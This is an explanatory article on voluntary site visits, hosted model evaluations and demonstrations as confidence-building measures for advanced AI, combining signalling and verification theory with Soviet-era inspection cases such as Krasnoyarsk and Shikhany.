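# Voluntary site visits, hosted evaluations and demonstrations as ways to build trust over advanced AI

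## What voluntary visits, hosted evaluations and demonstrations are

Voluntary site visits, hosted evaluations and demonstrations are ways for a state or company to let foreigners check something about its technology when no treaty requires it to. During the Cold War, governments invited one another's observers to military exercises that might otherwise have looked like a threat. Researchers, officials and AI companies now discuss similar invitations for advanced AI, and some governments already test foreign companies' models with the companies' consent.

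Voluntary visits, hosted evaluations and demonstrations are types of confidence-building measures, steps states take to reduce suspicion and avoid unwanted conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these measures from arms control, which sets limits and reductions. Confidence-building measures instead rely on transparency and cooperation, and leave each side free to build what it likes.

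The host issues the invitation and controls the site or the model, and the visitor is the foreign expert, official or institute that accepts. In a voluntary visit, the host opens a site, decides how much of it to open, and can close it again. In a hosted evaluation, outsiders test an AI model on terms that the host sets, usually on the host's own computers. A demonstration is narrower because the host stages it to prove one stated fact about an object or a system.

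*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) gives the example of a demonstration in which an army shows foreign officers an armoured vehicle that uses AI to navigate. The officers learn that the army has this capability and learn something about how it intends to use it, but the army does not share the software, the algorithm or the training data. Miotto concedes that such a demonstration would be limited in scope.

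### How they differ from treaty inspection

In a treaty inspection, an agreement requires a state to grant access and gives the inspectors rights of their own. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a strong example. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while inspectors from the other side watched a plant in Utah.

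Voluntary visits differ from treaty inspections most plainly in who decides on access. A state that wants a voluntary visit has to wait for an invitation, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention any member state may request a "challenge inspection" of any facility on another member's territory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) borrow the convention's rule for a draft treaty to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator.

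In a hosted evaluation, the company decides where and how outsiders may test its models. Under the draft treaty, officials of an international technical body test models at that body's own facilities or in monitored data centres, using methods the body chooses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside access to leading models depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to "black-box" use, in which testers send in questions and read the answers, much as a customer would.

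A treaty can penalise refusal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's council finds a violation, it can require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, and as a last resort the draft authorises military strikes on that hardware. No state has adopted any of this, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist. Treaties in force have milder penalties, which a determined state can withstand. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and endured the sanctions that followed. A company or government that declines to host a voluntary visit breaks no promise, and the only consequence is suspicion from anyone who expected an invitation.

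Voluntary visits and treaty inspections differ less on publication, because treaty inspectors keep secrets too. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, though the agency still publishes regular, detailed reports. Under a voluntary arrangement, the host and visitor have to negotiate what can be published. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

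Some arrangements include both required and voluntary visits and demonstrations. All 57 member states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have accepted the Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness. The German Federal Foreign Office (2025) calls it "politically binding", which is a weaker commitment than a treaty. As the OSCE's *What are military facility visits?* explains, the Vienna Document requires states to accept up to three inspections a year and to invite others to see certain activities or new types of major weapons. It also encourages them to host visits voluntarily to dispel concerns about military activity. The visitors then report back to all the member states.

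In the European Union, evaluations of AI models can be compulsory rather than voluntary. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act had, since 2 August, let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation and fine their providers.

### What there is to see in an AI company

A frontier model is among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. Visitors have less to look at in a company that builds such models than in a missile factory, and much of it is files.

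The most valuable files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so a host has good reason to restrict access to them. With the weights and the "activations", the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, a visiting researcher can study what happens inside the model, which they can't do by conversing with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this "white-box" access.

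Training code and training data come next, and show how the company made the model and what it trained the model on. *Frontier AI Auditing* groups them with logs, internal documents and "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Helpful-only models are useful to testers because an ordinary model may refuse to explain how to make a poison even if it is able to, which leaves the tester with little information about its abilities. At the start of 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of how a company had trained its model, though developers relied on such information to be confident in their own safeguards.

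Test results are easier to hand over. Companies already publish "system cards", documents that set out a model's intended uses, limits and safety test results. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that a card often describes a base model, while the public gets a version the company has trained further, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. The problem is worse between rival states, since either may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. A sceptical visitor will therefore ask to rerun the tests.

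The data centre is the one part that resembles a traditional inspection site. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that if growth continued, the data centre for the largest training run of 2030 would need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Such a building would be hard to hide, and visitors could check its chips for tampering and compare what they find with the operator's usage reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technical verification methods that are not ready yet.

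A tour of the machines reveals little about their purpose, however. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare them with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. But the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector of AI chips has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much harder to agree on than whether a substance is present.

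A company's security is also worth seeing, because its promises about how it will use a model mean little if a thief can run a copy. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Showing visitors the defences also reveals where they are, so hosts face an awkward choice about what to show.

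Finally, a host can identify the people who can stop a release. Shoker and colleagues suggest that states publish their procedures for approving AI systems, or simply name those responsible for approving worrisome capabilities. Naming them reveals almost nothing about the technology, but it also proves very little, so a visitor would want to meet them and ask when they last refused approval.

### Hosts and visitors

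States developed voluntary visits and demonstrations for their own bases and weapons, but private companies own most frontier models. A government can order an army barracks opened to visitors, but it cannot give a foreign delegation a private company's model weights or training data unless the company agrees or a law compels it. For this reason, Shoker and colleagues hold that many confidence-building measures for AI must involve people outside government, and that either the laboratories or the relevant government bodies could carry them out.

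Another obstacle is that governments may not know what AI capabilities exist within their own borders. Participants in the workshop behind that paper warned that this could make it hard for policymakers to give assurances to other countries. A government in that position would need to visit the laboratories in its own country before offering visits to others.

Companies can issue invitations themselves. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported. But export law may restrict what a company can show to a foreigner.

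The most likely visitors are government testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, including those of American companies. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, abbreviated as CAISSI in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Private evaluators and university researchers can also visit.

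It is hard to recruit good visitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear inspectorates recruit from a field with few private employers, but an AI institute has to recruit people the companies would gladly hire. A visitor may therefore be assessing a future employer.

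### From the 2023 workshop to staged plans

In 2023 OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote the proceedings with academics and think-tank researchers. The proceedings list crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, system cards, marks that identify AI-made content, joint crisis simulations, collaborative red teaming, and sharing datasets and evaluations. The list does not include visits to laboratories, and the proceedings mention observers at exercises and on-site monitoring only as examples from history.

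Collaborative red teaming, in which several parties jointly try to make a model misbehave, comes closest to a hosted evaluation. Shoker and colleagues pointed to a public test of several companies' models planned for DEF CON, a hacker conference, that summer, and to Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise that a NATO centre runs every year. Locked Shields drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. They added that red teaming a model often means finding out what it can do, and requires little background in machine learning. Officials and diplomats could therefore take part and see the risks for themselves.

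Sharing evaluations would let laboratories use common tests to measure how reliably their models refuse dangerous requests. The case for sharing depends on the claim that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals can cooperate on the first while guarding the second. That claim holds reasonably well for methods of testing refusals, but less well for tests involving weapons. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain sensitive knowledge, some of which American arms export rules control. According to Shoker and colleagues, many laboratories avoid this problem by testing only with information the rules do not cover. Shared tests built that way would leave out some of the knowledge that governments most want to keep from spreading.

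Miotto is more doubtful about openness between rivals. He expects states with advanced military AI not to admit its flaws to an adversary, and notes that experts disagree on whether anyone can test such systems properly. He therefore recommends demonstrating hardware but not software. His argument is about militaries, and it applies less to companies that sell models to the public, because they already publish some of their models' failings.

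Later plans arrange the steps in order. Belfield proposes a path to an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. National institutes first evaluate models, then share data and run joint tests. Next, governments agree on common safeguards at summits and begin to monitor whether companies follow them. Trial audits and inspections of data centres come last.

Scher and colleagues start instead with the United States and China. In their first stage, the two governments issue a joint declaration, share information about AI developments and make limited declarations about chips and research. In the second, they send each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. These reports cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but leave out weights and algorithms. Each side also gives notice of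 very large training runs. The two governments do not negotiate limits until the third stage, when they also try out ways to verify how the other uses its chips. A binding agreement follows in the fourth. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it.

Both plans leave physical access until late, although Scher and Thiergart regard it as a substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Physical inspection may be the simplest check to carry out but among the hardest to agree on. One reason, according to Belfield, is that states would first need pilot projects to find procedures that do not accidentally leak information.

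In this literature, visits by a rival state's experts to a frontier laboratory are still only proposals. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a discussion in Washington the following month, where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said "the short answer is no" when asked whether arms control suited AI at this stage.

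### What every visit has to settle

Suppose a company invites engineers from a foreign institute to check its claim that an unreleased model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. Someone must first choose which engineers come and which version of the model they test. If the company chooses both, the engineers may test a version prepared specially for their visit.

The two sides must also decide who holds the data. If every transcript stays on the company's servers, the engineers will write their findings from notes, and nobody at home can check their work. The company will want to protect its weights, and both sides will want to keep dangerous answers from spreading, but the engineers must see enough to judge the claim.

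The company may expect something in return, perhaps a public statement of approval, or its government may want to examine a model in the visitors' country in the same way. Lawyers on each side also have to check whether the law allows the engineers to see what the company proposes to show them, which can depend on the engineers' nationality.

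## What an invitation tells a sceptical visitor

The invitation itself gives the engineers in that example modest evidence in the company's favour before they test the model, because a company whose claim is false has more to lose from their visit and is less likely to invite them. A clean result is further evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for updating a belief, shows how much each should raise their confidence in the claim.

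Call a host "honest" if its claim is true and "hiding" if it is false. A "clean" visit is one in which the visitors find nothing that contradicts the claim. Then:

posterior odds of honesty = prior odds × P(invite | honest) / P(invite | hiding) × P(clean visit | invited, honest) / P(clean visit | invited, hiding)

P(invite | honest) is the probability that an honest host sends an invitation, and the other terms work the same way. Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often an honest host and a hiding host would produce what the visitor has just seen. A ratio of one leaves the visitor's belief unchanged.

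### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A visitor starts with odds of 1:1, or a 50% belief that the host is honest. An honest host sends an invitation with probability 0.8 and a hiding host with probability 0.4. The invitation therefore doubles the odds to 2:1, and the visitor's belief rises to 67%.

An honest host passes the visit with probability 0.95, which leaves some room for misunderstandings and false alarms. If the host picks the route, a hiding host can steer the visitors away from trouble and passes with probability 0.7. A pass then raises the odds that the host is honest to about 2.7:1 and the visitor's belief to 73%, only six points higher than before the visit. If the visitor picks the route, a hiding host passes with probability 0.2, and a pass raises the odds to 9.5:1 and belief to 90%.

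How much a successful tour should reassure a visitor depends almost entirely on how likely a host with something to hide is to pass. If an honest host were certain to pass, the visitor's belief that the host is honest would be 74% after a tour on the host's route, instead of 73%. Visitors therefore gain much more by insisting on conditions that would expose a dishonest host, such as choosing the rooms on the day or rerunning the tests themselves, than by helping an honest host's tour run smoothly.

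If no invitation comes, belief falls to 25%, because a hiding host stays silent with probability 0.6 and an honest one with probability 0.2.

The terms of an invitation can also be evidence. A host with something to hide may prefer not to invite visitors at all if it has to let them choose the route. If its chance of inviting them fell from 0.4 to 0.1 under those terms, the invitation alone would raise the visitors' belief that the host is hiding nothing to 89%, before the visit took place.

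Visitors who start out suspicious end up less convinced by the same visit. A visitor who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the host is honest would raise that to 23% after a visit that finds nothing wrong on a route the host chose, or to 51% if the visitor chose the route. Real visitors would have to guess all these probabilities, but two people who disagree about a visit can use the rule to find which guess they disagree about.

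### Why cheap gestures persuade little

A gesture persuades a sceptical visitor when a host with something to hide would lose more by making it than an honest host would. Both hosts can offer a tour of the lobby equally easily, and both will, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A lavish reception is no more persuasive, because both would spend the same on it.

Political scientists call such a gesture a costly signal. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate. He developed the idea in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the book's model on people in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

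In the model, two states choose whether to cooperate, first over one set of stakes and then over another. Neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile state gets 2 from exploiting its partner and only 1 from mutual cooperation. Both kinds lose equally when exploited, but only a hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating when its partner does.

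Let t be the probability each state assigns to the other being benign, and let the first round be worth α times as much as the second. Under these payoffs, when t is below one half, cooperation in the first round can separate benign states from hostile ones if α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). If α is lower, a hostile state has reason to cooperate at first so that it can exploit its partner in the second round, when more is at stake. If α is higher, even a benign state will not risk cooperating in the first round. The range is 0.67 to 2 if t is one in three, but only 0.2 to 0.25 if t is one in ten.

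Kydd concluded that benign states can find a way to reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The arithmetic supports him, but it also shows that only a narrow range of first steps will work when mistrust is deep. For an AI company, a tour of the lobby is too small a step and handing over the model weights is probably too large. Letting visitors ask an unreleased model their own questions is somewhere in between.

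Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. They told each player the odds that their partner was benign and varied the first-round stakes from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes. Cooperative signals were more informative when the first-round stakes were higher. Benign players sent less than 60% of these signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half the players had been benign, those shares would correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 5.7.

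Cooperation in the first round still persuaded players less than the theory predicts. Even when each player had a two-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round at most 54% of the time. Some benign players refused to cooperate in the first round even though cooperating would have benefited them. When their partners cooperated, these players raised their trust by less than the cooperators did, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may be more rational than students. But a host would be unwise to assume that a visit that finds nothing wrong will reassure a suspicious visitor as much as it should.

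Visitors can also make an invitation weaker evidence by rewarding it too readily. In the model in *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a state that reliably repays cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate too, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. Hosts with something to hide sometimes invite visitors, as Soviet officials did in 1987 when they showed American congressmen the Krasnoyarsk radar, which broke a treaty. If praise or trade concessions made the hiding host in the worked example as keen to invite visitors as the honest one, the invitation would provide no evidence, and a clean visit on the host's route would leave the visitor's belief at 58%.

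### Osgood's small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood approached the problem from the host's side, asking how a government could begin to reassure an enemy without endangering itself. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) gives ten rules for a strategy he called GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction".

A state following GRIT takes a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for a deal. It announces each step in advance, invites the other side to respond in some form, and carries out the step on schedule whether or not a response comes. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. Otherwise, the state continues with steps of about the same risk. Osgood also wanted each step to be as unambiguous and as easy to verify as possible. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions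 50 Years Ago and Today*, a step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had changed.

An AI company could follow the same pattern by letting a foreign institute test a released model, then an unreleased one, and then a version without safeguards, taking each further step only after the institute's government had offered something comparable.

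Osgood's main evidence was the summer of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country tested first. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the move and said he had halted production of strategic bombers. Further exchanges followed. These steps may not have been part of a plan. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reported that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. However, Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that two boxes of Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book. The episode is good evidence that a conciliatory step can draw a response, but weaker evidence for Osgood's rules.

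The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz objected at the time, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, that the strategy relied on the Soviet Union being willing to reciprocate and on officials behaving rationally under stress. Osgood's rule about grading the risk partly answers this objection, since a state that gets no response does not take a larger risk.

A harder problem is that a step small enough to be safe for an honest host is usually also safe for one that is hiding something. Small steps add up only if each gives a hiding host a new chance to fail. In that case, ten steps that each multiply the odds that the host is honest by 1.2 would together multiply them by about six. But a company with one secret can make ten concessions that don't risk revealing it. Bidgood cites a similar objection by Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures a partner who behaves well over small matters will do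 so when more is at stake.

Kydd (2000) is more hopeful. The mathematical model in *Overcoming Mistrust* shows that small initial gestures can overcome mistrust within a group. Both arguments can be right if the gestures grow. The early ones persuade little, but they lead to requests that a host with something to hide would have to refuse.

### When silence gives a host away

In the worked example, a missing invitation halved the visitor's belief. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that silence can be far more damaging. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to a buyer.

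Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and outsiders know this. If all five stay silent, outsiders will assume that each has the average score of 3. The companies with scores of 4 and 5 therefore do better by proving theirs. The average among the silent companies then falls to 2, so the company with a score of 3 proves its score too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the company with a score of 2 does the same. Only the company with a score of 1 stays silent, so outsiders can deduce its score with certainty.

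This result, often called "unravelling", depends on companies losing nothing by proving their scores. Suppose instead that proving a score means revealing trade secrets worth 1.2 points to the company. The companies with scores of 4 and 5 still prove theirs. The company with a score of 3 would be left with 1.8 if it did the same, less than the 2 that outsiders assume of silent companies, so it stays silent and outsiders can no longer tell this middling company from the worst one.

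Innocent reasons for secrecy lower P(invite | honest) in the odds rule. If that probability fell from 0.8 to 0.5 in the worked example, a missing invitation would leave the visitor's belief that the host is honest at 45% instead of 25%, so the visitor would learn almost nothing from not being invited.

Governments have had innocent reasons to resist inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Britain resisted military inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Inspectors would have found weakness rather than cheating, and France might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help it against Germany.

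According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting his regime, and the United States invaded in 2003.

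An AI company that turns visitors away could be hiding a dangerous model or protecting a training method from competitors. A visitor can get a better idea of which by offering terms that protect the secret the company says it is worried about. If the company still refuses, its explanation becomes harder to believe.

### Access that reassures can also expose

Coe and Vaynman use the Iraqi and British cases to support a general theory. A state that could secretly arm has to reveal enough for its rival to catch it cheating, but the same access may show the rival how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

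In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet, and that sets a minimum level of access:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the work if it does not succeed. S is the value the deal creates for the two states compared with its collapse. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught, k is the cost of the secret work, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period. The left side is the most the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is its expected gain. If cheating is faster or more valuable, τ must be higher, which requires more access.

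The monitored state's fear of attack sets the upper limit on access. As access increases, the rival learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the rival would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal.

A deal with inspections is possible if some level of access reveals enough to reassure one side without making the other unsafe. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, such a level would always exist, and access would never need to be perfect.

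The gap between the two limits depends on what else the inspectors might see. In the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty became possible after American negotiators settled for access to one production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Information barriers take this approach further by reducing a secret measurement to a yes or no.

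A host's fears may also be exaggerated. Before the treaty, Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections to inspection had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country. Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials believed or said about the risk, so their cases are better evidence that fear of exposure blocked agreements than that the fear was justified.

### Testing the condition on a model evaluation

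A hosted evaluation usually places no limits on the host, so it doesn't need to deter cheating on a deal. Instead, it needs to give the visitor at least enough access to change their mind. Suppose the engineers were at first 50% sure that the company's model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, became 67% sure when the invitation arrived, and need to be at least 85% sure. Suppose also that an honest company has a 95% chance of passing their tests. These figures and the others below are invented.

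| What the engineers can use | Chance that a hiding company passes | Belief after a clean result | What the company exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own test results | 0.9 | 68% | Very little |
| Their own questions to the finished model | 0.7 | 73% | Ways around its safeguards |
| The same, plus a version that does not refuse | 0.3 | 86% | Dangerous answers |
| The same, plus weights, activations and training data | 0.1 | 95% | The model and how the company made it |

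The condition holds if the company will accept any level of access short of the last row, because the engineers need the version that does not refuse and the company is willing to provide it. If the engineers needed to be 95% sure, only the last row would be enough, and no level of access would be acceptable to both sides. Engineers from a rival state might start with a 20% belief in the company's honesty. They would reach only 83% even with access to the weights, so no visit on this list would satisfy them.

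Some features of frontier models make the trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to need more intrusive checks if it is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology. A dangerous skill inside a general-purpose model is all three. Secrets are also hard to separate, because engineers who can question a model about biology can question it about anything else it knows, unless the company filters their questions. If the company's government uses the same model in its armed forces, a foreign visitor who finds a way around the safeguards may have found a way to attack a military system.

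Coe and Vaynman also expect less risk where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. These conditions fit the American companies better than a military laboratory. Foreign institutes can also buy access to a commercial model and test it without an invitation, so a hosted evaluation of such a model is worth the trouble only if it offers something customers cannot get, such as an unreleased version or one without safeguards.

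A third party could ease the trade-off by examining everything and reporting only whether the claim is true. Coe and Vaynman think this could work in principle if both sides trust the third party to report honestly and keep the rest secret. Iraq's experience gives a company good reason to ask whether the testers also work for anyone else.

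## Who chooses what visitors see: Soviet and Russian sites, 1986 to 1994

Between 1986 and 1989 the Soviet Union showed foreigners some of its most secret military sites. Evgeny Velikhov arranged most of the visits. He was a physicist, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. His usual partner was Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that favoured arms control. The Soviet side chose the sites and the NRDC chose the delegations, so critics in Washington could object to both.

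### Seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to stop too. The Reagan administration refused. Von Hippel (2013), an American physicist who took part in several of the visits, writes that the administration argued that nobody could verify a halt and that it needed to test warheads for new missiles. That October, Velikhov suggested to him that a private organisation might verify a halt instead. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the NRDC and the Soviet Academy agreed on 28 May 1986 to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country, to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban.

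Seismologists from both countries began work near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. The Americans brought their own instruments, which recorded the higher frequencies that help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the team tested the stations in September 1987 by setting off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons beside the test site. Three American congressmen and a group of reporters watched. The scientists ran a similar trial in Nevada the next April.

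The Soviet military strongly opposed the project and won one important condition. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the agreement required the scientists to switch off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed, as it did in February 1987. The stations could have detected a secret test during the moratorium, and they showed how well the local rock carried seismic waves, but they could not measure the weapons tests that followed.

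In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took another six years to agree to a halt. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, credit the project with helping to refute the American allegation that the Soviet Union had broken an agreed limit on the size of tests, and with getting stalled talks moving. But van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainties of seismic monitoring because they wanted testing to continue. Better seismometers could not satisfy officials who mainly wanted new warheads.

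### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A few days after the explosions in Kazakhstan, Velikhov took the congressmen to a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a defence against missiles. This one stood about a thousand miles inside the Soviet Union and faced across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called it a violation and suspected it was meant for "battle management", tracking incoming missiles and directing interceptors at them. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites.

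The delegation of three congressmen, four staff members and two scientists spent four hours there. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) describes their access to the two buildings as "wide but not unlimited". They took about 1,000 photographs and carried home samples of the concrete. They found shoddy construction, no protection against a nuclear blast, and at least two years of work still to do. They also concluded from the spacing of the receiver's components that the radar's wavelength was too long for battle management.

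The visitors announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", because it was unfinished. It was unfinished, but that did not make it legal, because the treaty restricted where the radar stood and which way it faced, and American satellites had already shown both. The State Department said it saw no reason to change its view. On 16 September, days after the delegation came home, the Senate repeated its demand for the radar's demolition (Reagan Library, 1987).

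Each government already had a document that undercut its public position. Katayev (1986), an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged in a December note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. Six months earlier, an internal CIA report had concluded that the radar was for early warning and that Soviet planners had put it in the wrong place to save money. The CIA declassified the report only in 2000.

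In October 1987 Gorbachev offered to stop building the radar for a year, and in November five senior Soviet officials sent him a memo advising him to seek American concessions in return for action on it. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, publicly admitted the breach in 1989 and said that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The Soviet Union then began to tear the radar down. An American presidential report of 1993, which Hafemeister summarises, called the radar a clear-cut violation without military significance, so each side had been partly right.

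### Chemical weapons at Shikhany

The display at Shikhany, a chemical weapons base on the Volga, had a much larger audience. The Soviet Union had not admitted that it possessed chemical weapons until April 1987. On 6 August, according to a Soviet paper for the Conference on Disarmament, the country invited everyone negotiating a worldwide ban on these weapons to visit on 3 and 4 October and see its standard munitions and a mobile unit for destroying them.

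Visitors saw 19 munitions, from a hand grenade to warheads for tactical missiles. A poster beside each listed its toxic agent, calibre and fuse, and staff answered questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Put Chemical Arms on Display* quotes the base's commander as saying "practically all types of chemical munitions" were there. NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* reports that some Western officers in the 110-member delegation doubted this claim. The British government called the visit "a welcome, albeit limited, step", according to the UK Parliament's *Chemical weapons*.

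The officers could examine each shell on the table, but they could not check whether anything had been left out. A display cannot prove that the hosts have shown everything, however open they are, because that depends on what is in the places visitors have not seen. Later evidence also supported the doubters. In the early 1990s Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed that its laboratories had been developing a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok.

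The display still had some useful consequences. Foreign negotiators visited an American chemical weapons site that November. In December the Soviet government gave a figure for its stockpile for the first time, about 50,000 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*. Western estimates had been ten times higher. Narrowing that gap required declarations and inspections, which governments agreed to in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

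### Lasers at Sary Shagan

The Pentagon had made a more specific claim about Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan. The 1985 edition of its booklet *Soviet Military Power* said that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers there capable of attacking satellites, and it printed an artist's drawing of a beam rising from a domed building. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site. The Central Committee turned him down within a week, after its staff warned that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was.

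Velikhov got permission two years later, and ten Americans arrived on 8 July 1989. According to *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989), they saw 19 ruby lasers of five watts each in the building from the Pentagon's drawing. A separate building held a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, whose beam reached the main building through an underground tunnel. Only one or two kilowatts of its power reached the mirrors that aimed the beam. The mirrors had no cooling, and the computer took punched cards. The operators had tracked aircraft carrying special reflectors at up to 70 kilometres, but had never managed to track a satellite continuously. When the visitors showed their pictures to experts from American weapons laboratories, one exclaimed "Toys!" At the time, the United States was testing a laser of about a megawatt in New Mexico.

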